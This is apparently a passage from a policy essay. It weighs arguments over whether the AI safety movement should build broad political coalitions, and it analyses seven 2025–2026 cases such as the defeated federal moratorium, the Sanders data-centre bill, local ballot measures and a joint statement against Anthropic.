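Allies also care about who funds a coalition. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that some child-safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition when they realised that OpenAI was paying for it. Parents' groups have particular reason to distrust an AI company, but an undisclosed grant from people who mainly fear superintelligence could cause similar resentment.

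Some organisers answer that a vote counts no matter who encouraged it. Leicht replies that a few thousand activists matter to a politician mainly as a sign of what millions of others think, and that donor funding makes them a less reliable sign. This was a good reply in 2025, but since the midterms politicians have had better evidence of what voters think. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. People in exit polls tend to rate any issue the pollster mentions as important, but even a much lower figure would be hard to attribute to a few donors.

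### The effect of extreme allies

Radical activists can help moderates by drawing attention to an issue, or hurt them by making the whole cause look dangerous. Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021, did both. The public disliked its tactics, and the group said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the protests with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups made progress and policy changed.

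Leicht accepts that radicals can help, but only if the public can tell them apart from the moderates. In AI safety the two often share donors, friends and a small set of ideas, and few outsiders know the field well enough to distinguish a protest group from a research institute. In *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), Leicht adds that some moderates must also want a milder version of what the radicals want. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to data-centre construction that month, Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the whole idea within hours, using words such as "idiocy" and "China First," and moderate Democrats did not offer a milder version.

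*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply by a supporter of a pause, says that this defines success too narrowly. Campaigning for a pause makes people more aware of the danger in general, which builds support for other measures, such as controls built into AI chips. Two senators' first reactions can't show whether this works, since a change in public opinion could take years to reach them.

Violence endangers the movement more than an unpopular bill does. The man arrested for the attack on Altman's house had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, and had written online about existential risk. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. Earlier, in late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist said to belong to another group, Stop AI. That group also condemned violence.

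Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate activism have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might expect. The comparison is fair but limited, and the essay gives no figures. The arrested man had already found a nonviolent group, and an organisation with an open chat server can't choose who reads its messages.

Sherman's own career shows that careless language can do damage too. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement, and the two parted ways a little over two weeks later. Podcast clips had surfaced in which Sherman said the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' laboratories and "burn them down." Sherman regretted the wording and said the point was that people would reasonably want to shut AI down. The episode supports Leicht's warning about blunt messengers,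 but it also shows that a research organisation can cut ties with one quickly, at least when it employs them.

### Separate groups instead of one movement

Leicht's alternative is separate organisations, each speaking for a particular group on a particular issue. The model is Encode, which describes itself as a voice for young people and has made progress with laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Other groups could represent workers or artists. Because each has a narrow purpose, newcomers have less room to change it, and a scandal in one does less harm to the rest.

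Encode's record counts in favour of this plan, since it was one of the three sponsors of California's SB 53. But if the same few donors paid for ten such groups, a journalist could expose them as manufactured just as easily as they could expose a movement, and the exposure might do more damage. Leicht also likes these groups partly because outsiders would not see them as primarily about AI safety, but that is honest only if the members of a group campaigning for new laws want those laws for their own sake.

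In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht goes further and recommends keeping some questions out of public debate for now. Leicht argues that once voters care strongly about AI, its politics will depend on the cost of living and the president's popularity, regardless of a policy's merits. Officials and experts should therefore handle subjects that need precision, such as rules for the most advanced models, for as long as possible, ideally until the next presidential election. Leicht is troubled by the objection that this is undemocratic, but answers that elected representatives may work out a policy first and let voters judge it afterwards.

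McCoy calls Leicht's outlook a kind of "anti-politics." The objection is strongest if the danger is as great as the AI safety community believes, because people have an unusually strong claim to a say in a decision that could kill them. The plan is also hard to carry out, because nobody can expect AI to stay a technical subject after an election in which more than half of voters said it influenced their choice.

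### Seven coalitions

Seven cases from 2025 and 2026 make it possible to compare these arguments with what coalitions actually did.

| Case | Who joined | Demand | What they won | Was existential risk part of the demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws, July 2025 | Populists in both parties, artists, AI safety campaigners | Let states go on regulating AI | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 | No |
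| National Conservatism conference, September 2025 | Religious and nationalist conservatives | No agreed demand | Attention within the Republican Party | Only for some speakers |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientists, conservative broadcasters, former officials, celebrities | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | No law | Yes |
| London march, February 2026 | PauseAI, Pull the Plug, artists, environmentalists | Each group had its own | A larger protest than before | Yes, for PauseAI |
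| Sanders and AI safety leaders, early 2026 | Left-wing populists, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Halt data-centre construction until Congress acts | A bill with almost no chance of passing | Yes, among several concerns |
| Local votes on data centres, November 2026 | Residents | Reject or restrict local projects | Almost every vote | No |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | AI safety researchers, AI ethicists, accelerationists | Reject Anthropic's claim to be safe | Publicity | Loss of control, but not extinction |

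The defeat of the moratorium is the biggest victory on the list, and both sides claim it. It united people who agreed on very little. Leicht writes that it came to be about everything "from artists in Nashville to doomers on War Room", Steve Bannon's programme. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state is home to many musicians, was one of the moratorium's best-known opponents. Senators felt less strongly than the margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

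The coalition's members did not need to agree on a policy, because they could all get what they wanted if states stayed free to act. Leicht believes this is why the coalition worked, and that such alliances can block laws but will struggle to write them. PauseAI took part, but Leicht considers its contribution tiny compared with Bannon's. So although the case is good evidence that a broad coalition can be powerful, it is poor evidence that the AI safety community can build one.

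### Conservatives and the AI safety community

Two months later, many speakers at the National Conservatism conference in Washington attacked the AI industry. They objected to mass unemployment, sexual chatbots, the decline of family life, insults to religion, and rule by Silicon Valley. One speaker suggested working with labour unions, a surprising idea for that audience. Bannon closed the conference by calling AI a "bottomless pit" and saying that nobody understood its downside.

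The AI safety community was divided about these possible allies. Some thought that people who believed the world was in danger should take any help they could get, as the United States did when it fought alongside the Soviet Union. Others doubted that the alliance would last. Many of the speakers' complaints were that AI was too left-wing or secular, and a company could answer those by training a conservative chatbot without doing anything about loss of control. Some also feared that the speakers would drop the issue if President Trump told them to. A third group wanted to keep the subject out of party politics by courting both sides equally.

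The conference is weaker evidence than it first appears that conservatives have converted to AI safety. Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who called for a holy war against AI developers and talked most about extinction, already belonged to the AI safety community. Most of the other speakers treated superintelligence as one more grievance against an industry they disliked.

Some of the same people signed a more specific demand in October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser. The text listed several worries, including human extinction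 and people losing their economic value, so people with different concerns could sign it.

This was an incompletely theorised agreement, and it still covered existential risk because an AI safety organisation wrote the text. The signers did not have to agree on how governments would define superintelligence, who would enforce a ban, or what anyone should give up for it. No government has adopted the ban, and the companies have kept building more capable systems.

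### Marching together with different demands

PauseAI and a new group, Pull the Plug, marched together in London on February 28, 2026. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up Pull the Plug with a former film story editor. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes speeches about extinction, autonomous weapons and corporate power, picture-book illustrators angry that AI companies had used their work, and marchers who repeatedly brought up water and data centres. About 300 people took part at the peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Pull the Plug put the day's total at 500, including a discussion afterwards.

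The two groups kept their own demands. PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules (PauseAI, 2026). Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies whose decisions on AI would be legally binding. PauseAI's British branch also kept its own sign-up page, so that people concerned about art or water use would know what they were joining. This limits the danger of capture, but the groups have not yet had to decide what to do if a government offers to meet one group's demands and refuses the other's.

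### Sanders and the data-centre bill

In February 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares met Bernie Sanders at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's offices in Berkeley. The meeting was a change for the institute, which had long regarded persuading the public as a distraction. Sanders began to talk in the Senate about human extinction, and in March he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would ban new data centres until Congress passed laws that made AI "safe and effective", shared its economic gains and stopped it from raising electricity prices.

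Transformer considers the bill badly designed because it never defines "safe" or "effective" and does not explain how to reach an international treaty. Transformer also describes AI safety as a "very junior partner" in the coalition. Sanders discussed extinction at length when announcing the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" to describe immigration raids, deepfakes and electricity costs. She is widely expected to inherit Sanders's supporters, so the coalition's attention to existential risk may depend on Sanders, who is 85. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, has also accused established AI safety groups of "coziness" with AI developers.

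Leicht thinks the AI safety community gained less from Sanders than it believes, because the left wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway. AI fits that wing's general case against corporations, and the meeting only made the turn happen sooner and added some talk of extinction. Leicht also thinks the bill could do harm. Chips, money and engineers would move to other countries if the United States alone stopped building, and development would resume under governments that voters could not influence. A treaty would prevent this but take years, and politicians who needed a success before an election would settle for the domestic ban.

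According to the discussion below *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, the bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to any country without laws that protect humanity from existential risks and also protect workers and the environment. Existential risk is therefore in the text of the bill as well as in Sanders's speeches. Leicht replies that companies could get around the export ban by moving their supply chains over time and gathering the chips already abroad.

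Leicht and the critic disagree most about how much influence the AI safety community would have. Leicht fears that it could be strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to decide what kind of pause. The critic finds it odd to worry about such a specific level of influence, and expects the national security establishment to resist any pause that left China free to continue. Leicht's fear has some basis, since small groups often help to put a subject on the agenda and then lose control of the details to larger ones. But the critic is right that opposition to AI is growing whether or not the AI safety community joins in, so staying out would not stop a bad bill either.

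### Votes on data centres

Residents have won far more than anyone else on the list. In November 2026, local voters in ten states went against the industry in 40 of 41 data-centre ballot measures, by Gage's count. Huq (2026) counts 46 of 47 in *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local*. The industry lost all but one measure by either count, and the difference may come from late results or from what each writer counts as a data-centre measure.

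These campaigns confirm the organisers' belief that people fight hard over what affects them directly. They are much weaker evidence that such fights lead people to worry about existential risk, since a town can reject a data centre without taking any view on advanced models. Huq, who supports the campaigns, argues that they have to become something larger and hopes that state and local action will eventually lead to national regulation. Gage found that even some populists thought data centres were the wrong issue to attach to AI regulation.

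### The statement on Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that the company is "not a safe AI company." Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signers a "rare coalition". They include Soares, the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, and Guillaume Verdon, who helped to found effective accelerationism under the name "Beff Jezos". Geoffrey Irving, who has put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, signed alongside Thomas Dietterich, who turned down a survey because its questions seemed to favour "AI-doomer" views.

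The wording helps explain how. One sentence accuses Anthropic both of weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation." A safety researcher can sign because of the first charge and an accelerationist because of the second, though the researcher probably wants stricter rules and the accelerationist fewer. They may also mean different things by "safe," as members of a conflationary alliance do. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) presents the statement as a protest against self-improving AI, but Verdon probably doesn't see it that way.

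The signers asked for no law, so they never had to face this disagreement. The statement could still matter if it makes investors or employees question the company's reputation. But the signers could not easily turn it into a campaign for legislation, because they would split over the first draft of a bill.

### How far the record supports each side

The clear victories, over the moratorium and the data centres, came when people wanted to stop something, which a coalition can do without agreeing on what should happen instead. None of the seven cases produced a new law that limits advanced AI, but fairly narrow alliances of AI safety groups, other campaigners and sympathetic legislators got such laws passed in three states. The evidence so far therefore favours Leicht on writing laws.

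The evidence favours the organisers' case for a broad movement when the goal is to block legislation. If Congress again tries to cancel state laws on AI, the AI safety community will need the artists, parents and populists who helped last time. Those who have since dismissed these groups' worries about water or copyright as ignorant may find them reluctant to help again.

There is less evidence on capture than either side suggests. Existential risk stayed in the demand when an AI safety organisation wrote it, and was absent or secondary when someone else did. But no AI safety group in these cases gave up its original aim because new members wanted something else. Mostly, the AI safety community joined coalitions that other people led and had little influence, as junior partners usually do. Capture is still a reasonable prediction for a broad movement, but no such movement exists yet.
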